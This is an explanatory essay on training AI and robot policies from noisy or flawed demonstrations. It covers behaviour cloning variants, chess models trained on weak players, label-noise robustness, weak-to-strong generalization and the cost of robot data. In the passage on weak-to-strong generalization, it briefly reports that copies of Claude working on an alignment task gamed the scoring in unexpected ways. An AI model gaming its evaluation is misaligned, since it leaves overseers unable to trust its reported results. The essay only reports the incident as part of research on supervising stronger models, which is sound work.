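The method depends on a good choice of Δ. At Δ = 0, it is ordinary behavior cloning. If Δ is twice the size of the largest action, every set contains every action, and any deterministic policy has the lowest possible loss, whatever the person did. Counter-BC can do worse than ordinary cloning when Δ is much too large. Sagheb and Losey recommend starting with a small Δ and increasing it while the robot improves, which requires some way of testing the robot.

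In their user study, 20 people with an average age of 24 used a joystick to make a robot arm play air hockey. After they practiced for two to five minutes, the researchers recorded each of them for two minutes. Some participants missed the puck or hit it off-center. The researchers pooled the recordings and trained each method on random samples of 200, 400, 800, 1,600 and 3,200 actions. They repeated this ten times for each sample size, so each method had 50 trials on the real arm.

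Counter-BC hit the puck more often than behavior cloning, a version of ILEED, and a method by Sasaki and Yamashina that favors people's most common actions. All three differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001). Counter-BC also took less time per hit. The comparison with ILEED was unfair, though, because the researchers ran it without labels showing who had made each recording, which it was designed to use. That version of ILEED barely moved the arm.

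Counter-BC also usually did best in simulations. But when the simulated demonstrator usually took the optimal action and was sometimes disturbed by noise, the method that favors the most common action sometimes did better, for the same reason that a vote works on the gripper's key presses.

In a later version of the paper, Sagheb and Losey add that Counter-BC suits continuous actions with few dimensions and people who are all trying to teach the same task. It wouldn't help an operator who has the left and right keys backwards, because the intended action is far from the recorded one.

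### How close to random these people were

None of the people in these studies appears to have acted nearly at random. The studies don't report η or β for them, but most of the recordings show completed tasks. Kulkarni and colleagues assume that someone has already removed the failures. Removing failures excludes most nearly random behavior, since it rarely completes the task.

The lay users were clumsier, but half of their recordings were enough to train a policy that succeeded at the Can task 86 percent of the time. Even for one older participant, whose full set of recordings led to no successes, training on a filtered set led to six successes in 20 trials. Lee and colleagues' failed Can recordings are not random either, because they begin with the same reaching movement as the successful ones.

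Sagheb and Losey simulated the noisiest demonstrators by adding uniform noise of up to ±1 to actions with a maximum size of 1. This noise never reverses a full-strength movement, but it reverses a movement of size 0.2 about 40 percent of the time. Counter-BC got worse as the noise increased, though less so than the other methods.

Removing whole recordings would probably help little when the data are nearly random. Suppose half of the recordings come from a gripper operator with η = 0.1 and half from one with η = 0.9. A perfect filter that keeps half of them raises the share of deliberate presses from 50 to 90 percent. If every recording instead comes from the operator with η = 0.9, each attempt of twenty presses contains two deliberate ones on average. Some contain more by chance, but even a filter that found the best half would raise the deliberate share only from 10 to 15 percent. By the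 rule for voting on key presses, this barely makes up for losing half the data. Smoothness would be a poor criterion for choosing which half to keep, because an operator who presses left many times in a row by chance moves as smoothly as one who presses forward on purpose.

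## Chess and language models that outdo the records they copy

Chess servers hold far more recordings of flawed decisions than any robotics laboratory. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used games from Lichess to test whether a model that only copies weak players can beat all of them. Lichess gives each player a rating, which rises with wins and falls with losses. The researchers started with about a billion games and trained one model on those by players rated up to 1000, a second on those by players rated up to 1300 and a third on those by players rated up to 1500.

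Each model was a small language model with 50 million parameters that learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game. The training data contained moves and results, but no rules, boards or ratings. The models had no earlier training, so everything they learned about chess came from these games.

Each model then played 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, a strong chess program, and lost any game in which it failed five times in a row to produce a legal move. The first two models reached ratings of about 1500. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 450 points above an opponent scores about 93 percent of the available game points. The third model did not beat the best players it had copied.

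### Choosing the most probable move

The models outdid their sources only at low temperature. At temperature τ, a model raises each move's probability to the power 1/τ, then rescales the results to add up to 1. At τ = 1, it plays each move about as often as people did, including blunders. At τ = 0.001, it almost always plays its most probable move. A perfect copy of the gripper operator with η = 0.9 would press the intended key 32.5 percent of the time at τ = 1 and 93 percent at τ = 0.1.

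Zhang and colleagues prove that a model can't outdo the best player it learns from by copying alone. Suppose two players face the same position. Each plays the good move 40 percent of the time and otherwise makes the same blunder every time, but the two players' blunders differ. A model that copies their pooled games perfectly plays the good move 40 percent of the time and each blunder 30 percent. Its average result is the average of the two players' results, so it can't beat the better player. But pooling the games makes the good move the most common one, and a model that always plays the most common move does better than either player.

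The limit on plain copying holds for any number of players, as long as each is equally likely to have supplied the record of any position. Lowering the temperature overcomes this limit whenever the most common move earns more, on average, than the best player does. This is always true for a single demonstrator who follows an optimal policy apart from uniformly random slips, and for a group in which each person acts optimally in one kind of situation and at random in all others. With 100 such people, 99 percent of the pooled records of any situation are random, but the right action is still the most common. The proofs of these results assume unlimited data.

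To find out where the improvement came from, the researchers used Stockfish to evaluate the positions in 100 games played by the model trained on players rated up to 1000.

| Temperature | Plays Stockfish's first choice | Average chance of winning, as Stockfish estimates it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6% | 37.8% |
| 0.75 | 25.1% | 38.8% |
| 0.001 | 29.6% | 40.0% |

The average gain was only about two percentage points, but in some positions low temperature raised the chance of winning by more than five points. This fits the idea that weak players make reasonable moves until they commit a serious blunder. It also suggests that the players' moves were far from random. A typical position has around 30 legal moves, so random play would match Stockfish's first choice about 3 percent of the time.

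Most positions after move 16 occur only once in the data, so the model can't be counting votes position by position and has to treat similar positions alike. Its internal activity gives some evidence of this, since it tended to be similar for positions with similar chances of winning. Unlike ILEED, which Beliaev and colleagues tested on chess endgames, the model needed no labels showing who made each move.

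### Why the third model gained nothing

Zhang and colleagues suspect that the games of players rated up to 1500 were not varied enough. In positions that occurred more than 100 times in a sample of a million games, the moves varied most in the data capped at 1000 and least in the data capped at 1500. They suggest that a player rated 1000 may resemble a noisy version of a player rated 1500, but that a player rated 1500 does not resemble a noisy version of a player rated 2000. The mistakes that better players still make may come from things none of them understand, and a vote among them can't correct those mistakes.

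The evidence for this is thin. It rests on three sets of games and a measure of variety that leaves out most of the middle game. Varied moves also don't show that the mistakes are independent, because players may be choosing among several good moves. The first two models both stopped near a rating of 1500, which may be the limit for a model of this size that plays from text alone. In that case, the third model could not have beaten its sources whatever games it learned from.

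### Other ways to outdo one's sources

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways in which a model can outperform everyone it learned from. One of them, *skill denoising*, averages out the sources' errors, which requires those errors to be uncorrelated. To test it, they invented facts about fictional people and places, so that a pretrained language model could not already know the answers. Simulated sources then wrote about these facts, each knowing a random share of them and holding a random false belief about each of the rest.

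The model learned from 100 sources that each knew only 20 percent of the facts, yet it answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly when it always chose its most probable answer. On average, 20 sources gave the right answer to a question, while the other 80 scattered their errors over many wrong answers. If 30 of those 80 had shared a misconception, the model would have repeated it.

The number of sources mattered even though the total amount of text stayed the same. Each source repeats its own false beliefs, so more text from the same source does not help correct them.

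*Skill selection* can work even when people share misconceptions, if they write mostly about subjects they know. Suppose a lawyer is right about law 90 percent of the time and about medicine 10 percent, and a doctor is the reverse. Averaged equally over the two fields, each is right half the time. But if each makes 90 percent of their statements in their own field, a model that simply copies what they write is right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent of the time, even without lowering the temperature. In the experiments, the model reached near-perfect accuracy with sources that each knew 1 or 10 percent of the facts, as long as there were enough sources and they wrote mainly about what they knew.

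In *skill generalization*, the model combines facts that do not all appear in any single source. One source might give the town where a singer was born, and another the country that town is in. On such questions, a language model with a billion parameters was right 34 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for a simple shortcut. When the model wrote out the intermediate step, it was right more than 60 percent of the time.

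### A hundred random labels for every correct one

Image labeling tests nearly random supervision more directly. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) started with correctly labeled pictures and added up to 100 randomly labeled examples for each one. They trained ordinary neural networks on this mixture without marking which labels were correct, then tested them on clean data. The table gives the heaviest noise they used on each collection of pictures and the matching noise level η.

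| Pictures | Random labels per correct one | η | Share of labels that are right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ten handwritten digits | 100 | 0.99 | 10.9% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10, ten kinds of object | 10 | 0.91 | 18.2% | 85% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 categories | 5 | 0.83 | 16.8% | 70%, counting the network's top five guesses |

Random labeling would make 10 percent of the MNIST labels right, so the network learned from a surplus of less than one percentage point. Each picture appeared about 101 times, once with its correct label and otherwise with random ones, so its most common label would be right only about 16 percent of the time. The network did much better than that because thousands of different sevens look alike, and the small surplus of correct labels adds up across them. In a separate check, accuracy was essentially the same when the random labels went to new pictures instead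 of repeated ones.

Neural networks learn in small steps, each based on a batch of examples. Random labels push the network in different directions, so their effects largely cancel out, while correct labels push it in a consistent direction. Larger batches therefore made training more robust to random labels.

Learning from mostly random labels takes a great deal of data. To reach 90 percent accuracy on MNIST, the network needed about 2,000 correct labels when each came with 10 random ones and about 10,000 when each came with 50. Including the random labels, the total rose from about 22,000 to about 510,000, a factor of 23. The rule for voting on key presses, in which the data needed grows with 1/(1 − η)², predicts a factor of 21.5.

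Rolnick and colleagues also tested structured noise, in which some wrong labels are more common than others. With 20 noisy labels per correct one, accuracy on MNIST stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the most common wrong label was about as frequent as the right one. It made little difference whether the more common wrong labels were digits that people and networks easily confuse. They did not test cases where a wrong label was more common than the right one.

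*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that, with uniform noise and unlimited data, suitable networks reach the best possible accuracy if the share of wrong labels is below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of possible labels. For ten digits, the limit is 90 percent wrong labels, and the hardest MNIST test had 89 percent.

### A strong model with a weak teacher

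The chess models and image classifiers learned from scratch. Pretrained language models start with a lot of knowledge, which might let them correct errors that a vote can't. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI as a stand-in for a future in which people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new questions. Then they trained a much larger model on those imperfect labels and measured

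performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the score of the same large model trained on correct answers. A student that only matches its teacher recovers 0 percent of the gap, and one that reaches the ceiling recovers 100 percent.

Students almost always beat their teachers, but by widely varying amounts. On 22 language benchmarks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered more than 40 percent when teacher and student were close in size and almost nothing when the teacher was tiny. In predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, they recovered only about 10 percent.

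Burns and colleagues wanted the student to learn the intended task without copying its teacher's errors, so they added a term to the training loss that strengthens the student's confidence in its own predictions, even when they differ from the teacher's labels. On the language benchmarks, this raised the share of the performance gap recovered from about 25 to nearly 80 percent for the largest student with the smallest teacher, but it didn't help on every task.

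Unlike in the vote, more data can hurt here. With unlimited weak labels, a student trained to predict them would copy the teacher's errors perfectly and recover nothing. The students did better because they learned the correct pattern before the errors, and longer training often made them worse. On the language benchmarks, stopping training at the best moment would have raised the recovered share by 15 percentage points, but finding that moment requires correct answers.

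The kind of error mattered as much as the number of errors. Burns and colleagues made several sets of labels with the same accuracy. The student could far surpass labels that had been flipped at random, but it improved little on labels whose errors followed a pattern it could easily reproduce. In the extreme case, they wrote the teacher's answer into each question, so the student could simply copy it, and the recovered share fell from about 20 percent to 0.2 percent.

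*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically, finding that the student's main limits are the quality of its teacher and overtraining on the teacher's labels.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes a more recent attempt. Two researchers spent a week tuning earlier methods on small open models and recovered 23 percent of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five more days and recovered 97 percent on a set of chat data. But according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the results did not carry over to production. The copies could use a server that evaluated their attempts, and computing the recovered share requires correct answers, so some of the improvement may have come from that feedback instead of the weak labels. Anthropic also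 acknowledges that the copies gamed the scoring in ways it had not expected.

### What the model already knew

A pretrained model may have seen the task before, in which case weak labels only bring out answers it has already learned. Burns and colleagues call this *pretraining leakage* and ran one test that avoids it. They took a vision model pretrained on pictures without labels and trained it on the labels of an older image classifier that was right 56.6 percent of the time. The student reached 64.2 percent, compared with 74.9 percent when it trained on correct labels. It had not learned the answers in pretraining, but it had learned features that made the true categories easier to learn than the teacher's mistakes.

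Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, measured when during pretraining a model becomes able to outperform a weaker teacher. They took 154 saved versions of one language model and 317 of another from different points in pretraining, and trained each on a weaker model's judgments of which answers were helpful or harmless. The earliest versions did not beat their teachers, but later ones did, and their accuracy eventually leveled off. The researchers trained only a final layer on top of the frozen model, so this training could not supply knowledge that an early version lacked.

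*From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves that a strong network can outperform a weak teacher even without pretraining, starting from random weights. The network's advantage must then come from its structure and the way it learns.

Prior knowledge can greatly reduce the amount of data a model needs. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyze a student that must find one direction among d dimensions, after pretraining has narrowed the search to s of them. The student needs about s^1.5 examples, up to logarithmic factors. If d is 10,000 and s is 100, it needs around 1,000 examples, while a standard learner without that knowledge needs at least 10,000. The student's remaining error still depends on the teacher's accuracy.

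Sometimes the model's prior knowledge is enough on its own. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that uses no outside labels. It searches for a set of answers that are logically consistent and that the model can easily predict from one another. On the GSM8K math problems and on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the method matched training on correct answers. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) traces the supervision to the pretrained model, which has learned from an enormous amount of human text.

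Language models can also improve when trained with random rewards, where a coin toss decides which of the model's answers earn a reward. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a set of math problems by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Almost three quarters of the improvement therefore required no information about which answers were right. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards.

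Researchers still disagree about why. One possibility is that a quirk of the training algorithm strengthens useful habits, such as reasoning in code. Another is that the Qwen model had already seen the test. Given the first 60 percent of each problem, it could complete 54.6 percent of the problems, compared with 3.8 percent for a Llama model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that much of the apparent gain came from the model adapting to an unfamiliar prompt format. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) replaced the math problems with random text and found that results differed sharply depending on whether the prompt kept an instruction to solve a math problem. This suggests that the prompt brings out abilities the model already has, which random rewards can then reinforce.

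Improvement after training on very noisy demonstrations is therefore weak evidence that the demonstrations revealed what anyone wanted. A better test would also train the same model on purely random data and count only the improvement beyond that baseline. Zhang's chess models and Rolnick's image classifiers pass a version of this test by design, because they had no prior training.

Prior knowledge can also point to the wrong goal. Suppose a pretrained robot initially assigns a 95 percent probability to people wanting the mug, which is straight ahead, rather than the screwdriver, which is straight behind, but the operator wants the screwdriver. At η = 0.9, the robot needs about 80 key presses on average to reach even odds between the two. At η = 0.99, it needs about 7,400. As demonstrations get noisier, the robot's choice of goal depends more on what people usually want than on what this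 operator wants.

### Why a robot arm is harder

The models that succeeded when trained from scratch relied on huge numbers of records with shared structure. Even the 90 percent result on MNIST with 50 random labels per correct one took half a million labels, and the chess models drew on a collection of a billion games. Robomimic has 300 recordings per task. Each contains many moments, but consecutive moments are nearly identical, so they provide much less information than the same number of independent decisions. A robot's mistake can also end the attempt, as on the shelf, whereas a wrong label on one picture has no effect on the next.

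Chess moves and image labels are discrete, so the most common choice is easy to identify. Robot arms move continuously, and two people almost never record the same movement. If people's errors are centered on the same intended movement, averaging works. But if half the people go around a glass on the left and half on the right, the average movement runs straight into it. The robot needs to group similar movements before it can choose the most common one, and with few recordings, it may be unclear where to divide the groups.

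Robot models also have less prior knowledge. Text on the internet contains many worked math problems and opinions about good answers, but very few records of the forces and positions needed to open a particular microwave. In Sojib and colleagues' study with older adults, even the pretrained model π0.5 usually failed to open the microwave when it was trained on all of a person's recordings.

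## What demonstrations cost, and how robot makers use flawed ones

Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote for other reasons. As Potter (2026) points out in *How to Train Your Robot*, no comparable stock of robot recordings exists, so robot makers have to pay people to produce them. The usual method is *teleoperation*, in which a person steers a real robot through a task. Potter considers expense its biggest drawback, because every hour of data takes up both a robot and a person. The controls are also clumsy and often give no sense of touch. As he understands it, only a fraction of the recordings are useful for training.

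### What an hour of recording costs

Equipment is the first expense. *AoE* (2026), a paper on recording people with wearable cameras, puts the cost of equipping one collector for teleoperation at more than $50,000. Hand-held grippers with a camera attached cost $300 to $800, and virtual-reality headsets or motion-capture gloves cost more than $2,000.

*What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs*, a newsletter analysis of China's robot-data factories, gives similar figures for humanoid robots. Leju, a Chinese manufacturer, sold 577 humanoids in 2025 at an average price of 308,100 yuan, or about $46,000. The equipment cost of each hour of data depends on how much a robot records before it wears out, which companies don't disclose. At Leju's average price, the robot would add 308 yuan to the cost of each finished hour if it produced 1,000 of them, or 62 yuan if it produced 5,000.

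Operators earn 21 to 26 yuan for each hour of their shift, but the same analysis estimates that the labor for one finished hour of recording costs between 265 and 2,244 yuan. If all of that went to operators, even the lowest estimate would pay for at least ten hours of work. Training, resetting the scene, waiting and failed attempts presumably account for much of the difference. The work is also monotonous. One operator in The Spokesman-Review's *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee.

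An hour of finished demonstration data sells for 500 to 1,000 yuan, so some factories may be selling below cost. AgiBot, a Shanghai robot maker, has published a dataset of 2,976 hours. At the estimated rates, the labor alone would have cost between 0.8 and 6.7 million yuan.

Filming people doing chores by hand requires no robot. *Sensors, head-mounted cameras, recordings* (Zhou, 2026), a Rest of World article republished by Scroll.in, describes a woman in her 50s who is paid 20 yuan an hour to film her housework for six hours a day. But her wage is a small part of the total cost. EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026) cites an unnamed industry expert who told the newsletter ChinaTalk that an hour of footage costs about 100 yuan to capture and another 500 to 700 yuan to prepare for training. The total of 600 to 800 yuan is no cheaper than the going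 rate for an hour of teleoperation. Customers may also specify the lighting, background and movements, and demand exclusive rights, so a vendor may be unable to sell the same footage twice.

Preparation is expensive partly because the footage doesn't contain robot actions. For EgoScale, a dataset of 20,854 hours covering 6,015 tasks, researchers had to estimate how the camera and hands moved. At ChinaTalk's rates, a dataset of that size would cost 13 to 17 million yuan. Yicai Global's *Embodied AI Adopts New Training Data Model* reports that datasets of human activity can now reach 500,000 hours.

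More collectors also means more variation in quality. Gasgoo's *Tech Giants Turn to “Crowdsourced Data Collection” to Train Robots* notes that collectors differ in habits and skill even after the same training. It also reports that 95 percent of the data from the retailer JD.com's collection project is valid by the company's own count, though a valid recording can still show a clumsy demonstration.

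Governments bear some of the cost. Local authorities in China ordered data-collection robots worth more than 1 billion yuan in 2025, according to an incomplete count in Gasgoo's *The "Data Thirst" of Embodied Intelligence, Is There a Solution?* By the end of that year, more than 50 data centers for humanoid robots were operating or planned there.

### How many good recordings one task needs

Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, measured how success grows with the number of demonstrations. One operator recorded 225 demonstrations of a single task, putting a green ball in a basket and ignoring two red ones, on a robot arm whose parts cost a few hundred dollars. Cowling trained four kinds of policy on 12, 25, 50, 100 and 200 of these demonstrations, then tested them on the real arm, allowing 30 seconds per attempt.

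ACT and Diffusion Policy were not previously trained on robot data. SmolVLA and π0.5 had already been trained on data from other robots. Both are *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The table gives success rates, mostly from 40 attempts each.

| Demonstrations | ACT | π0.5 | SmolVLA | Diffusion Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3% | 40% | 5% | 0% |
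| 25 | 28% | 70% | 10% | 30% |
| 50 | 45% | 68% | 53% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 75% | 35% | 20% |
| 200 | 88% | 73% | 38% | 40% |

Pretraining helped a great deal when demonstrations were scarce. With 100 or more demonstrations, ACT did at least as well as π0.5, although its lead could be due to chance. With 12, ACT usually closed the gripper in the wrong place. With 25 or 50, it often reached the ball but lost it, and with 100 it rarely made either mistake.

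The results leave open whether more data helps beyond 100 demonstrations, because each kind of policy trained for a fixed number of steps. A policy with 200 demonstrations therefore trained on each moment about 17 times less often than one with 12. For π0.5, the fine-tuning method mattered more than the amount of data. Training only 0.07 percent of the model's weights led to 4 successes in 110 attempts, while the method in the table trained 16.7 percent and led to 130 successes in 200.

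These results suggest that a simple task in a fixed setting needs 25 to 100 good demonstrations. The demonstrations lasted 17 seconds on average, so 100 of them take less than half an hour and would cost 240 to 480 yuan at the going rate in China. Collecting demonstrations becomes expensive when they have to cover thousands of tasks, objects and rooms.

Testing takes about as long as recording. If resetting the scene takes 20 seconds each time, 40 attempts can take up to 33 minutes. Fewer attempts give little information about how well a policy works. When Cowling tested the same policy twice, with ten attempts each time, the number of successes differed by two on average. Methods that use robot trials to tune a filter or a noise setting have to repeat this testing.

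### A systematic error in good recordings

Cowling's operator was competent but waited a median of 2.8 seconds before moving. Diffusion Policy learned to wait too, and when trained on the original recordings it failed to start moving in 106 of 110 attempts. When trained on recordings with the idle opening cut, it failed to start in only 15 of 150. SmolVLA, trained on the uncut recordings, failed to start in 94 of 200.

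How far ahead each policy plans may be part of the explanation. Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA predict about 1.6 seconds of movement, and in the first moments of most recordings, the correct prediction for that whole period was to stay still. ACT predicts 3.3 seconds, which usually includes the start of the movement, and it never froze. But π0.5 predicts no further ahead than SmolVLA and never froze either, so something else must also matter.

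More recordings would not have corrected the operator's delay, since nearly all of them included it. ACT took 0.6 seconds to start moving when trained on 12 demonstrations and 1.3 seconds when trained on 200, perhaps because it had learned the delay more thoroughly. Fixing the problem required recognizing that the operator never meant to demonstrate waiting, which a person saw quickly but the policies could not infer from the recordings.

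### When cheap, noisy recordings pay

Suppose a noisy recording costs a fraction k of what a good one costs. With independent slips, the amount of data needed grows as 1/(1 − η)², as the vote over key presses showed. Noisy recordings are then the cheaper choice when

k / (1 − η)² < 1, or η < 1 − √k

If each noisy recording costs a tenth as much as a good one, using noisy recordings is cheaper overall when η is below about 0.68. For example, a task that needs 50 good recordings at 10 yuan each costs 500 yuan. At η = 0.5, it needs 200 noisy recordings at 1 yuan each, which cost 200 yuan. At η = 0.9, it needs 5,000 noisy recordings, which cost 5,000 yuan, ten times the total for good ones.

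| Cost of a noisy recording, relative to a good one | Noisy recordings pay while η is below |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.29 |
| 1/10 | 0.68 |
| 1/100 | 0.90 |
| 1/10,000 | 0.99 |

Nearly random demonstrations therefore have to be almost free to be worth buying. This is unlikely if a company has to commission them, because carelessness saves money on only part of the process. ChinaTalk puts the cost of an hour of footage at 100 yuan to capture and about 600 yuan to prepare. If careless filming cut the capture cost to 10 yuan but didn't change the preparation cost, the total would fall only from about 700 to 610 yuan. Noisy footage would then be worth buying only if η was below 0.07. It might also take longer to check, which would cancel the saving.

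The rule also underestimates the harm done by noise. It ignores a constant factor that matters when the alternative is a clean recording. On the gripper's table, one visit to a square by a perfect operator is enough to learn the right move there, while ten noisy visits are enough only up to η = 0.52. If a slip can't be undone, as on the shelf, the penalty grows exponentially with the length of the task. For attempts of 20 steps, recordings at a tenth of the price are then worth buying only if η is below about 0.1. If the errors are systematic, like the idle openings, no discount makes up for them.

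Other costs are missing too. More recordings need more storage, computing and robot time, the robot wears out with use, and a clumsy operator can break things. But pretraining or pooling similar situations can reduce the number of noisy recordings needed.

Flawed demonstrations seem much more worthwhile when the recordings already exist. If a company pays for ten or more hours of work to get one finished hour, some of the other hours probably went into attempts that it recorded and then threw away. Keeping those attempts costs little beyond the labeling. A robot's own failed attempts also cost little, since nobody has to steer the robot while it makes them.

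### Labeling actions as better or worse than expected

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company in San Francisco, uses both kinds of recording. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, describe a vision-language-action model that trains on good and bad actions alike, with a label that tells it which is which. Their method, RECAP, repeats three steps:

1. The robot attempts the task. A person marks each attempt as a success or failure, and an operator sometimes takes over to correct a mistake.
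2. A second network, the *value function*, learns to predict from the camera images how many steps remain until success. Failed attempts get a large negative value.
3. The program uses these predictions to label every recorded action as positive or negative, and the policy trains on all of them.

The label depends on the action's advantage, as in implicit Q-learning. If V is the predicted total reward from a situation onward, and each step costs 1 point, the advantage of a single step is

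−1 + V(after) − V(before)

Suppose recordings from an operator with η = 0.75 show the gripper moving toward a mug ten squares ahead. The operator gains a quarter of a square per press on average, so, ignoring sideways drift, about 40 presses remain and V is −40. A forward press leaves about 36, so its advantage is −1 − 36 + 40 = +3. A backward press leaves about 44, which gives −5, and a sideways press gives −1. If the threshold is zero, only forward presses count as positive. (The real system looks several steps ahead and sets a separate threshold for each task.)

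During training, the policy receives the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" along with the images and the instruction, and learns to predict the recorded action. When the robot is in use, the label is always positive. In the example, a policy that had learned the labels perfectly would press forward every time, although only 44 percent of the recorded presses were forward. Amin and colleagues cite a proof that, if the advantages are accurate, this kind of policy does at least as well as the mixture of people and earlier policies that produced the data.

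CIQL-A also uses bad actions, but it penalizes them, and it scores actions with a hand-written rule about straight lines. RECAP learns its scores from outcomes, so a detour that works can score well. It doesn't infer the goal from the recorded actions, though. The task is given in a written instruction, and the people who mark successes decide what counts as completing it.

The system still assumes optimality in two cases. It labels every human correction positive, which Amin and colleagues consider reasonable if experts always correct well, though they also write that even experts can't guarantee consistent quality. When the model trains on demonstrations of a particular task, it treats all of them as positive because this worked slightly better. The labels are useful for the much larger and more varied data, which include tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations and the robot's own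 attempts.

The company tested the model on folding laundry, making espresso and assembling cardboard boxes. On the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption.

Much of this improvement came from practice and corrections, so it doesn't measure what flawed human demonstrations contribute. A more relevant result is that, before the robot practiced, a model pretrained with the labels and then trained on good demonstrations of the task did better than one pretrained without labels. But none of the data were close to random. If almost every attempt failed, the value function would predict failure from every state, and the labels couldn't separate good actions from bad ones.

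Physical Intelligence reported all of these results itself. Outside tests of its earlier model, π0.5, gave mixed results, both on Cowling's ball task and on the microwave in the study of older adults.

### Doing without demonstrations

In 2026, other developers also had robots learn from their own attempts. *Physical AI*, a survey from October of that year, describes alternating between collecting a batch of robot experience and training on it as a way to avoid needing the large amounts of data that continuous reinforcement learning often requires. It recommends that evaluations report completion times, human interventions and safety incidents as well as success rates.

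ENPIRE, a project by Nvidia, Carnegie Mellon University and UC Berkeley, uses AI coding agents to do much of the supervision. With some human feedback, an agent first sets up safety limits, a way to reset the workspace and an automatic check for success. It then runs a strategy, checks the result and improves the next attempt. A group of eight real robots reached success rates of up to 99 percent, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia research shows robots that train themselves through AI coding agents*.

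Training on human video still requires some demonstrations on a robot. Pretraining on EgoScale raised a robot hand's average success rate by 54 percent over a version without pretraining, and the hand folded shirts with up to 88 percent success after one robot demonstration. But the training also included matched recordings of people and robots between pretraining and that demonstration, so the gains don't show what video can do alone, as EconoTimes notes. Alan Fern, a robotics professor at Oregon State University, told Zhou that it was "very unproven" whether teleoperation and human video could produce robots that work in arbitrary surroundings.

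A general-purpose AI model can also control the robot directly. Le Fil Robotique's *À propos des politiques de manipulation à base d'agents* (2026) summarizes a November paper on one such system, AMP1, which had no demonstrations or training for the tasks. AMP1 succeeded in 104 of 108 attempts on real robots. On the RoboLab-120 benchmark, it scored 85.6 percent, compared with 49.2 percent for the best vision-language-action model.

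A large model that controls a robot directly may reason too slowly for tasks that need quick reactions. In *Cléo* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), the AI agent does its reasoning beforehand. It builds an environment, generates data in it and trains a small, fast policy, then repeats the process until the policy works on a real robot. It uses no human demonstrations of the task. The paper describes the resulting policies as fast, precise and forceful, on tasks that include coordinating several arms. World Labs' *Real-to-sim-to-real (R2S2R) as a scalable engine for training and evaluating robot policies* (2026) similarly reports that policies trained only in simulation ran for hours on physical robots. In both cases the evidence comes from the developers.

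If outside tests confirm that such systems work, there will be less economic reason to collect poor demonstrations of tasks that people can easily describe. An agent that can build a simulated table and check whether the mug has arrived doesn't need 5,000 clumsy recordings of someone trying to fetch it. Demonstrations remain useful for teaching preferences that people find hard to describe, such as how much care to take around a glass.
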